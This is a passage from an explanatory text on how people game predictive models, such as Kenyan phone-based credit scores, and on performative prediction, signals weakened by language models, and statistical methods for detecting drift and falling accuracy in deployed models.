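Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide whether to lend based on how applicants use their phones. Some borrowers have learned to exploit this. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then taken $30,000 in a day.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, which tested scores designed to withstand this kind of behaviour. The researchers' app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income.

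In some weeks, phone use had no effect on payment, which showed the researchers how people normally behaved. In others, the app paid for a single behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour from x to x′ costs ½c(x′ − x)². Someone who earns β per action then maximises βx′ − ½c(x′ − x)² and chooses

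x′ = x + β/c

They estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, in cents per action squared. A reward of one cent per text or call would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. People at the 90th percentile of skill found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners. Each participant faced either a standard rule or a robust one, and only some saw the formula. The standard rule for income came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful inputs. It added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule minimised

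average of [y − α − β(x + β/c)]²

where y is the correct payment and c varies between people. This scores each candidate rule on the behaviour it would produce. If everyone shifted by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the shift, so the damage comes from people who shift by different amounts. The robust rule for income kept most of the weight on calls, cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.107 cents, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

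Over all the characteristics the app tried to predict, the typical errors in weekly payments (root mean squared error) were as follows:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the rise to 9.3%. The gap between the two rules when people saw the formula is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but the gap for income alone could easily be.

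The predictions were poor to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the errors were about as large as the average payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence for allowing for manipulation than for judging people by their phone use. The researchers' model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule when participants could see the formula, but the actual error was $4.64, so manipulation reduced accuracy less than the model assumed. Real borrowers would have longer to learn than participants, whose challenges lasted a week. To compensate, the researchers taught participants ways to alter their phone use when they joined, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

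### What a lender can do about manipulation

Few lenders can run an experiment on this scale. A cheaper way to estimate the costs is to ask people how they think others would respond to each incentive. In the 2025 version, the answers of 171 people had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, simulations in the online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that rules based on those answers would achieve about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income but none for intelligence.

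Some inputs that are easy to fake are also informative, so reducing their weight often makes more sense than removing them. In the Kenyan data, average battery level was among the most predictive inputs and among the easiest to alter. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) recommends a method similar to the Kenyan one, in which the designer evaluates each candidate rule on the inputs people would choose if that rule were in force.

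Keeping the formula secret helps for a time. Participants who didn't see it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But one determined person can work out a secret rule, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did, and the law may require a lender to explain its decisions.

Lenders commonly retrain the score as behaviour changes. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show the danger of this, retraining alternated between two bad rules. Each rule fitted its own training data well, but their squared errors in use were about 4,200 and 1,500, compared with 7 for the robust rule. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did nearly as well as the robust method after four rounds and then got worse.

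A team that buys its score from a supplier can't refit it, but can test how easily people could change the result. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, propose listing the changes a person could feasibly make, drawing a random sample of them and counting how often the decision flips. If none of 299 sampled changes flips it, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of feasible changes would (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). This doesn't rule out manipulation, because applicants don't choose changes at random. An easy change that flips the decision may be a tiny share of all feasible changes, and many applicants may use it once it appears in an online video.

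### Responses that are real improvements

Some changes in behaviour are ones a lender should want. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving money in mobile accounts. Those savings raise their scores, and presumably also make them better able to repay. Similarly, a student who studies to pass an exam learns something. The Kenyan experiment doesn't show how common such improvements are, because its model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome. It covers only behaviour such as sending fewer texts, which doesn't raise anyone's income.

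To distinguish improvement from manipulation, we need to know whether changing the input changes the outcome, which is a causal question. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in "Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise" (2020) that anyone designing a rule to encourage improvement must solve a causal problem of this kind.

The lender can test this by telling a random half of refused applicants that savings count towards the score, and later comparing borrowers from the two halves who have the same score. If both groups default at 8%, the score means the same as before and the lender can publish the advice. If the informed group defaults at 12% and the other group at 8%, many of the informed borrowers have raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

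It also helps to choose inputs that applicants can improve most easily by becoming more creditworthy. An applicant can borrow from a friend to raise their balance on the day they apply, but a high average balance over six months is much harder to achieve without saving.

### Predictions that change the outcome

People who respond to a score change its inputs. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, even if nobody is trying to influence that outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate to cover it, and so makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative.

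Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using the model, and ℓ the loss, a measure of error. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it helps to create:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) for Z drawn from D(θ)

An optimal point is a θ that minimises PR(θ). A stable point is a θ* such that θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) for Z drawn from D(θ*). A stable model is therefore the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

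Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a toy and gives it more shelf space when the forecast is higher, so that average sales are 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast for the latest data is their average, so each retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5θₜ

If the first forecast is 0, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The forecasts approach 20, where the forecast equals average sales, and their distance from 20 halves each time. With a coefficient of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts after 0 would be 10, 22 and 36.4, and they would keep growing until the shop ran out of shelf space.

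Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves when θ changes by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. For squared error in the shop example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds when the coefficient is below 1.

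*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that could describe traffic. Drivers all avoid a road if an app gives it at least a 50% chance of a jam, and otherwise they all use it. The road is therefore clear when the app predicts a jam and jammed when it predicts a clear road. Retraining makes the app alternate between the two predictions, and it is wrong every time.

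A shop won't know its own coefficient, but a chain could estimate it by randomly assigning some branches the shelf space for a forecast of 10 and others the space for a forecast of 20. If the two groups sell 15 and 20 toys on average, the coefficient is (20 − 15)/(20 − 10) = 0.5, and the chain can calculate the stable forecast as 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The chain might not be able to estimate the coefficient from past records alone, because high forecasts and high sales would go together even if shelf space had no effect.

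### Why a stable model may be a bad one

The stable point is also optimal in the shop example, but this isn't always so. A lender might predict a default rate of ½ + θ for one group of borrowers and ½ − θ for a second, and act on those predictions. If the true rates are ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and ½ − (0.2 + 0.2θ), the stable point is θ = 0.25, where the lender predicts that 75% of the first group will default, and 75% do.

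The optimal point is θ = 0.333, where "optimal" means only that the predictions have the lowest average squared error. At this point the lender predicts an 83% default rate and only 77% default, yet the error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. Exaggerating the risk reduces the error partly by pushing more high-risk borrowers into default, which makes the outcome more certain.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable point can be the worst choice available. Suppose a company's software sets an advertising budget θ, which costs ½θ². Larger campaigns are more memorable, so the return on each unit of advertising is 0.6θ. Profit is then 0.6θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.1θ², which rises with the budget. But if the software treats the latest return, z, as fixed, it maximises zθ − ½θ² by setting θ = z, which is 0.6 times the previous budget. A budget of 10 becomes 6, then 3.6, and shrinks towards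 zero, where profit is lowest. The convergence condition holds throughout. A team whose model settles after several retrainings has learned only that the model is stable, and should still try quite different settings.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Predictions can even become more accurate because a product is doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) imagines a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. Those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the untreated patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, which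 makes the predictions more accurate.

With invented numbers, and 100 patients in each group, the result might be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

In this hypothetical example, twenty more patients die within six months, and the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better than before. A hospital that monitored only AUC would count this as a success. Doctors do, however, use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treatment they expect to be futile.

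Checking calibration would reveal a change here, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But calibration can also be poor because the model has helped patients. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the model will seem to overestimate the risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, since using it has changed no outcomes. They assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, so their precise rules for interpreting AUC may not apply where doctors treated only some patients.

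The hospital should compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial. With 100 fast-tumour patients in each arm, a fall in survival from 40% to 20% would be about three standard errors, so the trial would probably detect it. Better still, the hospital could investigate before deployment which patients benefit from the treatment, because a prediction of survival doesn't show this.

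### When a new tool changes what a signal means

A signal can also lose its meaning without anyone responding to the product. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why some signals are informative. Suppose a tailored cover letter takes a capable programmer 20 minutes and a less capable one two hours, and the better chance of being hired is worth an hour's work. Only the capable programmer will write one. In general, the signal works if

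cost for strong applicants < benefit < cost for weak applicants

If a language model reduces both costs to a minute, everyone sends a tailored letter and employers learn nothing from it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace. They used a language model to measure how well each application was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent on it. Before language models spread, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 (bids ranged from $30 to $250). Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with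 the site's AI tool, applicants had spent less time on the more tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert also used a model fitted to data from before language models to simulate the extreme case in which employers learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and employers ended up slightly better off because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires. Employers may therefore feel little pressure to find a better signal, even though able workers lose out.

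A company whose hiring filter learned from applications sent in 2022 should test it on recent hires and stop rewarding tailored applications if tailoring no longer predicts good work. Finding another predictor is harder, because information such as workers' reputations on the site explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A short paid task under supervision would be more informative because it is hard to fake, but it costs the employer more than reading a letter.

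Banks that identify callers by their voices have a similar problem, because they depend on voices being hard to copy. In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo got past Amazon's voice check more than 40% of the time within 30 seconds, and past some weaker systems 99% of the time within six attempts.

People are an unreliable fallback for detecting cloned voices. In "People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones" (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time, and identified AI-generated voices as fake only about 60% of the time. Detection software also depends on a regularity, which is that new fakes resemble old ones. "Deepfake-Eval-2024" (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. For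 audio, the detectors' AUC was 48% lower than on older benchmarks.

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had defeated voice authentication, and said he was alarmed that some banks still accepted it. Altman co-founded a company that verifies identity with iris scans, so he has an interest in the matter, but the research also supports his claim. Suppose 200 impostors call a bank each year and each success costs $5,000. If voice cloning raises their success rate from 1% to 40%, the annual loss rises from $10,000 to $400,000. The bank should stop accepting a voice alone for anything valuable, and also ask for confirmation on the customer's registered phone. This can still fail if a thief steals the phone and finds recordings of the owner's voice on it.

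The effort of writing can also limit how much people submit. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, relied on that effort to keep submissions to a number its moderators could check. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more insubstantial papers. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI" (October 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported in November that October's total had still reached a record 42,152. One month is too short to judge the limit, and the total might have been higher without it. But the limit doesn't restrict how many people can submit, and moderators still need another way to tell which papers deserve their time.

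## Detecting change while the product runs

A product usually keeps running after a regularity it depends on breaks, and its output still looks normal. Google Flu Trends published estimates that were too high for most of two years, and no error message appeared. A team therefore has to look for change, and the main difficulty is timing. True outcomes are the best evidence, but they often arrive last. The team can check inputs first, but many changes in inputs do little harm, and some of the worst failures happen without any change in them.

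### What a team can watch

A lender can compare this week's applications with its training data before it lends to any of the applicants. The comparison can't reveal a wave of layoffs that leaves the applications unchanged. It can also detect a change without showing whether applicants have become riskier. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign. The check adds an enquiry to every applicant's file, which can look as if riskier people have started applying.

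The model's outputs combine all the inputs, so they move little when a change affects only inputs that the model barely uses. But du Pisanie and colleagues warn that if one shift lowers the average predicted risk and another raises it, the two can cancel out, and an analyst who watches only the average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable. Outputs also can't reveal a change that leaves the inputs as they were, because a fixed model calculates its outputs from the inputs.

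Outcomes, which machine learning researchers call labels, are the only direct evidence of accuracy. They may be late, expensive or missing, and an average over all of them can hide a failure that affects one group.

The team can also watch the warning signs it recorded when it listed its assumptions, such as missed first payments or, for a driverless car, safety performance indicators. These signs are the easiest to interpret because each is tied to a known assumption, but they don't cover assumptions that nobody listed.

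### Tests that compare old data with new

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. For a single numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses

Z = the largest value of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| over all z

where F(z) is the share of cases with a value of at most z. If 30% of past applicants earned less than $30,000 and 42% of this month's applicants do, Z is at least 0.12. For categories, the chi-squared test adds up (O − E)²/E over all the cells of a table, where O is the number of cases observed in a cell and E is the number expected if the old and new data had the same mix.

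These tests take one input at a time, so they miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose past applicants were mostly young renters and older homeowners, and new ones are mostly young homeowners and older renters. The shares of young people and of renters may not have changed at all. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect this, because it compares whole cases:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

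Here k is the similarity of two cases, from 1 if they are identical to nearly 0 if they are very different. If nothing has changed, old cases are about as similar to new cases as to each other, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the cases between the old and new groups and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the real one.

Another method trains a classifier to tell old cases from new:

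1. Take equal numbers of old and new cases and split each group in half.
2. Train the classifier on the first halves.
3. Test it on the second halves, where guessing would be right half the time.

With 1,000 test cases, 527 or more correct answers would be significant at the 5% level. The classifier must not have access to dates or application numbers, because they would make the task trivial. It also ranks the new cases by how much they differ from the old ones. If someone can find the true outcomes for the top few dozen, the team will soon know whether the model predicts them accurately.

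Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such methods on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They altered the test images with noise, rotations, missing categories and other changes, and counted how often each method detected the change. The best method overall tested each of the classifier's output probabilities separately and corrected for the number of tests. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to distinguish old images from new ones detected only 21% with 100 images but 67% with 10,000.

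The tests also detected a difference between the digit collection's official training and test sets, which researchers generally treat as interchangeable. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues judged the difference harmless.

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its score and are now 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would call that change important.

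### The population stability index

Lenders often use a measure of the size of a change instead. They sort an input or a score into bins and calculate the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of cases in bin j when the model was built and Pⱼ is the share now. For two bins that go from 50/50 to 70/30,

PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

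By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and above 0.25 a substantial one.

The rule doesn't account for the number of cases or bins. With ten bins and only 100 new applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even if the population hasn't changed, and exceeds 0.1 roughly a third of the time. If a bin is empty in one of the samples, the index is infinite. du Pisanie and colleagues suggest also reporting the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the 70/30 example it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so 80% of the distribution is unchanged. This is easier to explain to a manager than the index.

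A more serious problem is that the index measures change in the inputs, and the lender cares about defaults. Here is what it would give for the three invented shifts from the start, in which the lender knows only whether an applicant's income is steady or irregular:

| | PSI of income type | Default rate the score predicts | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| Covariate shift | 0.42 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
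| Label shift | 0.004 | 8.4% | 16% |
| Concept shift | 0 | 8% | 16% |

The index raises an alarm only in the covariate shift case, where the score is still accurate for both types of applicant. In the other two cases, defaults have doubled but the index is almost zero. The index is still worth calculating, but a low value is not evidence that the score still works.

### Checking again and again

Suppose a team tests 200 independent inputs every day at the 1% level. If nothing changes, it will get an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year, and at least one on 87% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Testing each input at the 0.005% level (1% divided by 200) would reduce the days with a false alarm to about one in a hundred, but each test would miss more real changes. It is often better to test fewer inputs, starting with those the model depends on most.

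Checking a single quantity repeatedly causes a similar problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a stream of data whose distribution never changed and recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as new data arrived. The bound had a 10% chance of being wrong on any one check, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%, so a team that keeps checking such a bound will eventually get a false alarm.

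The statistician E. S. Page published a method for continuous checking, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up small excesses that would not be alarming on their own:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − r)

Here xₜ is the latest measurement and r is a reference level between the normal value and the value the team wants to detect. The team raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. Suppose 15 of the lender's 1,000 new borrowers normally miss their first payment each month. The lender sets r at 17 and h at 10, and the next five months bring 19, 20, 18, 20 and 20 missed payments. S rises to 2, 5, 6, 9 and then 12, so the team raises the alarm in the fifth month, even though no month exceeded the 2% limit on the lender's list. A lower h would catch the change earlier but cause more false alarms.

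CUSUM requires the team to know the normal level and decide what size of change matters. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, requires neither. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in "Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing" (2007). It keeps a window of recent measurements, such as whether each prediction was correct, and tries every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

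ε = √[(1/2m) ln(4n/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it drops the older part. The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ measurements, n is their total and δ sets the rate of false alarms. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. With 1,000 measurements in each part and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.11, so accuracy would have to fall from 92% to about 81% before ADWIN reacted. Software versions commonly use a tighter formula that takes account of the variance, but the method still needs a lot of data to notice a small fall.

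Neither method by itself limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that does, and that also ignores changes which leave performance intact:

1. Use labelled cases from before release to calculate an upper bound on the old error rate.
2. As outcomes arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

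The lower bounds come from a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all likely to be right at once. The team can therefore check as often as it likes, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the level it chose. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, provided the loss is bounded, as an error rate is.

The drawback is a slower alarm. In one of the simulations, 1,000 labelled cases left a margin of about 2.5 points in the first step. With that margin and a tolerance of 5 points, a model with a measured error rate of 8% would trigger an alarm only once the lower bound passed 15.5%. Averaging errors since the beginning delays the alarm further. If the error rate is 8% for ten months and 20% in the eleventh, the average is only 9.1%.

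One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. The guarantee is then on the average time until the first false alarm. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, that average is at least 1,000 steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method with repeated starts and shows that the more a shift raises the error, the shorter the expected delay in detecting it.

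### How many outcomes a team needs, and how late they come

Suppose a hospital's model was right 92% of the time before release, and the hospital wants to know if accuracy falls to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a single test, the number of labelled cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,220

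The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. If radiologists can check 20 cases a day, checking enough cases takes 61 days. Detecting a fall to 87% would take only about 213 cases, or 11 days. The calculation treats the original 92% as exact. If it too came from a sample, the hospital would need about 2,500 cases from each period to detect the smaller fall.

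Label delay adds to this time. If each diagnosis takes another 30 days to confirm, the hospital will detect the fall to 90% after about three months. The delay is much longer for loans. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that banks usually count a borrower as in default after three missed payments within twelve months. A bank therefore has to wait a year before it can fully compare its predictions with results.

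The first labels to arrive are also unrepresentative, because a borrower can default in the fourth month but can't finish repaying until the last. If the lender counted only loans with settled outcomes, it would find after six months that all of them had defaulted. It should instead compare the loans issued each month with earlier loans at the same age. If 10 of every 1,000 loans normally default within six months, and 20 of every 1,000 issued in March have done so, something has probably changed, and the lender can tell long before the year is up.

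Early signs such as missed first payments shorten the delay further, but they depend on another regularity, that people who miss the first payment tend to default. A government repayment pause would weaken that link.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to avoid the wait by estimating accuracy from the model's inputs and outputs alone. The simplest averages the model's confidence. If the model gives 60 answers with a probability of 0.9 and 40 with 0.7, we expect 54 + 28 = 82 of the 100 to be right. This assumes the probabilities are still calibrated on the new data.

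Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work without assumptions, but they also proposed a practical one. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was right on 92% of old cases, and 92% of all old cases had a confidence above 0.64, then the share of new cases above 0.64 estimates current accuracy. The model does not have to be calibrated, but the relation between its confidence and its errors must stay the same.

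A third method assumes label shift. Suppose a test for a disease flags 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, and the share of patients flagged rises from 17% to 31%. If those two rates still hold, the share with the disease, q, solves

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.31

so q has risen from 10% to 30%, and the test's accuracy has fallen from 89% to 87%. But if a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, the 10% is out of date and so is the answer.

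A team can also train a second model to predict where the first will make mistakes, but this assumes that the second model stays reliable when the first may not.

All four methods can miss concept shift because none of them uses new outcomes. When the layoffs begin but the applications stay the same, each method returns the same estimate as at launch.

A few true labels make the problem much easier. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model guess the labels of many cases and use a few true labels to correct for its mistakes:

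estimated error rate = error rate against guessed labels on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate against guessed labels) on the labelled cases

Suppose the error rate against guessed labels is 6% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, the error rate is 5% against guessed labels and 9% against the true labels. The estimated true error rate is then 6 + (9 − 5) = 10%. This estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, provided both groups of cases are random samples from the same period. Good guesses make it more precise. The method uses these estimates in a test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

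In an experiment on images with increasing noise, each time step brought one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, a test that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800, and a method without labels never did. When the monitored product was a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only test at about step 530. The improvement is modest, and the experiments allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm.

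This method works well in a hospital, where an expert can label an X-ray the day it is taken, but it is much less useful to a lender, because nobody knows yet which of this month's borrowers will repay.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Data can shift without much change in a model's measured accuracy. When labels are scarce, it is therefore a mistake either to treat every detected shift as a failure or to ignore all shifts as long as accuracy is stable. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a group of hospitals in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. They used a model that checked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and a drift test that combined the images with the model's outputs. The model's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but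 the drift test detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

The shift didn't lower the model's AUC, but that doesn't show patients were safe. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUC didn't measure how the model handled it as a separate disease. The "true" labels may also have become less accurate, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and a new disease may change how radiologists write. Kore and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the model when a drift alarm goes off. This seems right, because labels are expensive and the alarm helps the hospital decide when to buy them.

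Their artificial shifts show that an alarm's sensitivity can depend on which patients become more common and how many images are compared. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but only detected an increase in patients over 65 when it reached 30%. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected no increase, even of 50%. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 images.

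Drift can also mislead a hospital that does check labels. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the mix of its patients. The measured accuracy is 90.8%. If the mix of patients reverses, the true accuracy falls to 81.2%, but the monthly check still gives 90.8%. Comparing the sex of current patients with the old records would reveal the problem.

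In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated three things an alarm could mean: the data have changed, the change affects the model's output, or the change makes the output worse. They altered the numbers inside two chest X-ray networks in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six cases, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness, the internal monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%.

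Whether outputs are the better thing to monitor depends on the kind of error. The shift in the average output probability best predicted the worsening of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. But a signal from the internal numbers best predicted the loss of AUC. A team should therefore decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a monitor. Both networks fell short of the study's own quality standard, an AUC of 0.75, so the results show what the monitors measure but not how safe a hospital's model would be.

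People can misjudge how much a change will harm a model, so the harm has to be measured. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted handwritten digits in several ways, and shifting a digit to one side, which looks trivial to a person, hurt their network's performance most.

### Alarms that people will act on

Alarm fatigue sets in when staff receive so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. Suppose the team with 730 false alarms a year also gets four real ones. Only about one alarm in 180 is real, and nobody will investigate 180 alarms with equal care. Now suppose the team treats an alarm as urgent, and interrupts someone, only if a second, unrelated warning sign appears in the same week. If this happens for three of the four real changes but only 5% of the false alarms, the team would get about 40 urgent alarms a year, of which three are real, or one in 13. It could review the rest weekly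 so that it doesn't lose the fourth real change.

The second sign often comes from outside the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that use such context in monitoring. Its example is a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, and a drift test raises an alarm. The site may be running a campaign aimed at older shoppers, which will soon end. A competitor may be holding a sale, which has really changed how younger users behave. Or someone may have altered a data format and corrupted the records. The drop could be the same in each case, but the marketing calendar, competitor news and error logs would differ.

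Leest and colleagues report that engineers often know what is normal for their product but keep that knowledge in chat messages and private notes. The list of regularities is a better place for it. If the lender's list records that applications from students double every September, the monitor can compare this September with the last one, and an alarm will indicate a change beyond the usual increase.

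There is little official guidance on any of this. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It gives total workshop attendance as over 250, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The survey focuses on generative AI, but much of it applies to other products.

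Rao and colleagues list three barriers to monitoring: detecting drift and falling performance, the lack of reliable labels, and the effort of tracking a product over long periods. Participants also wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for acting on deviations. One asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when a team responds to alarms quickly. This matters because each response changes the data that the next test will use.

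Participants asked how often to monitor, whether "continuous" monitoring has to be literally continuous, and whether to run checks on a schedule or in response to particular events, but the document leaves these questions open. It records opinions and doesn't test any methods, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find hard than of what works.

Most products probably need both scheduled checks and checks triggered by events, and the schedule should depend on how fast harm builds up. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended service less than an hour after requests for help surged, so a daily report would have come too late. The lender can check its credit bureau data every day, because an error there affects every new decision, and missed first payments every month, because that data arrives no faster. It should also run an extra check whenever a supplier announces a change,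 a large local employer closes or a competitor stops lending, even if its statistics haven't changed.

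## Finding the cause and choosing a response

Suppose one of the lender's daily checks shows that applicants' average reported debt has fallen by 15% in a week. If the credit bureau has left some debts out of its files, the lender needs corrected files, and retraining the model on the faulty ones would do harm. If a new broker has started sending wealthier customers, the lender may not need to do anything. The team therefore has to find the cause, although it may need to limit the damage in the meantime.

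### The order of checks

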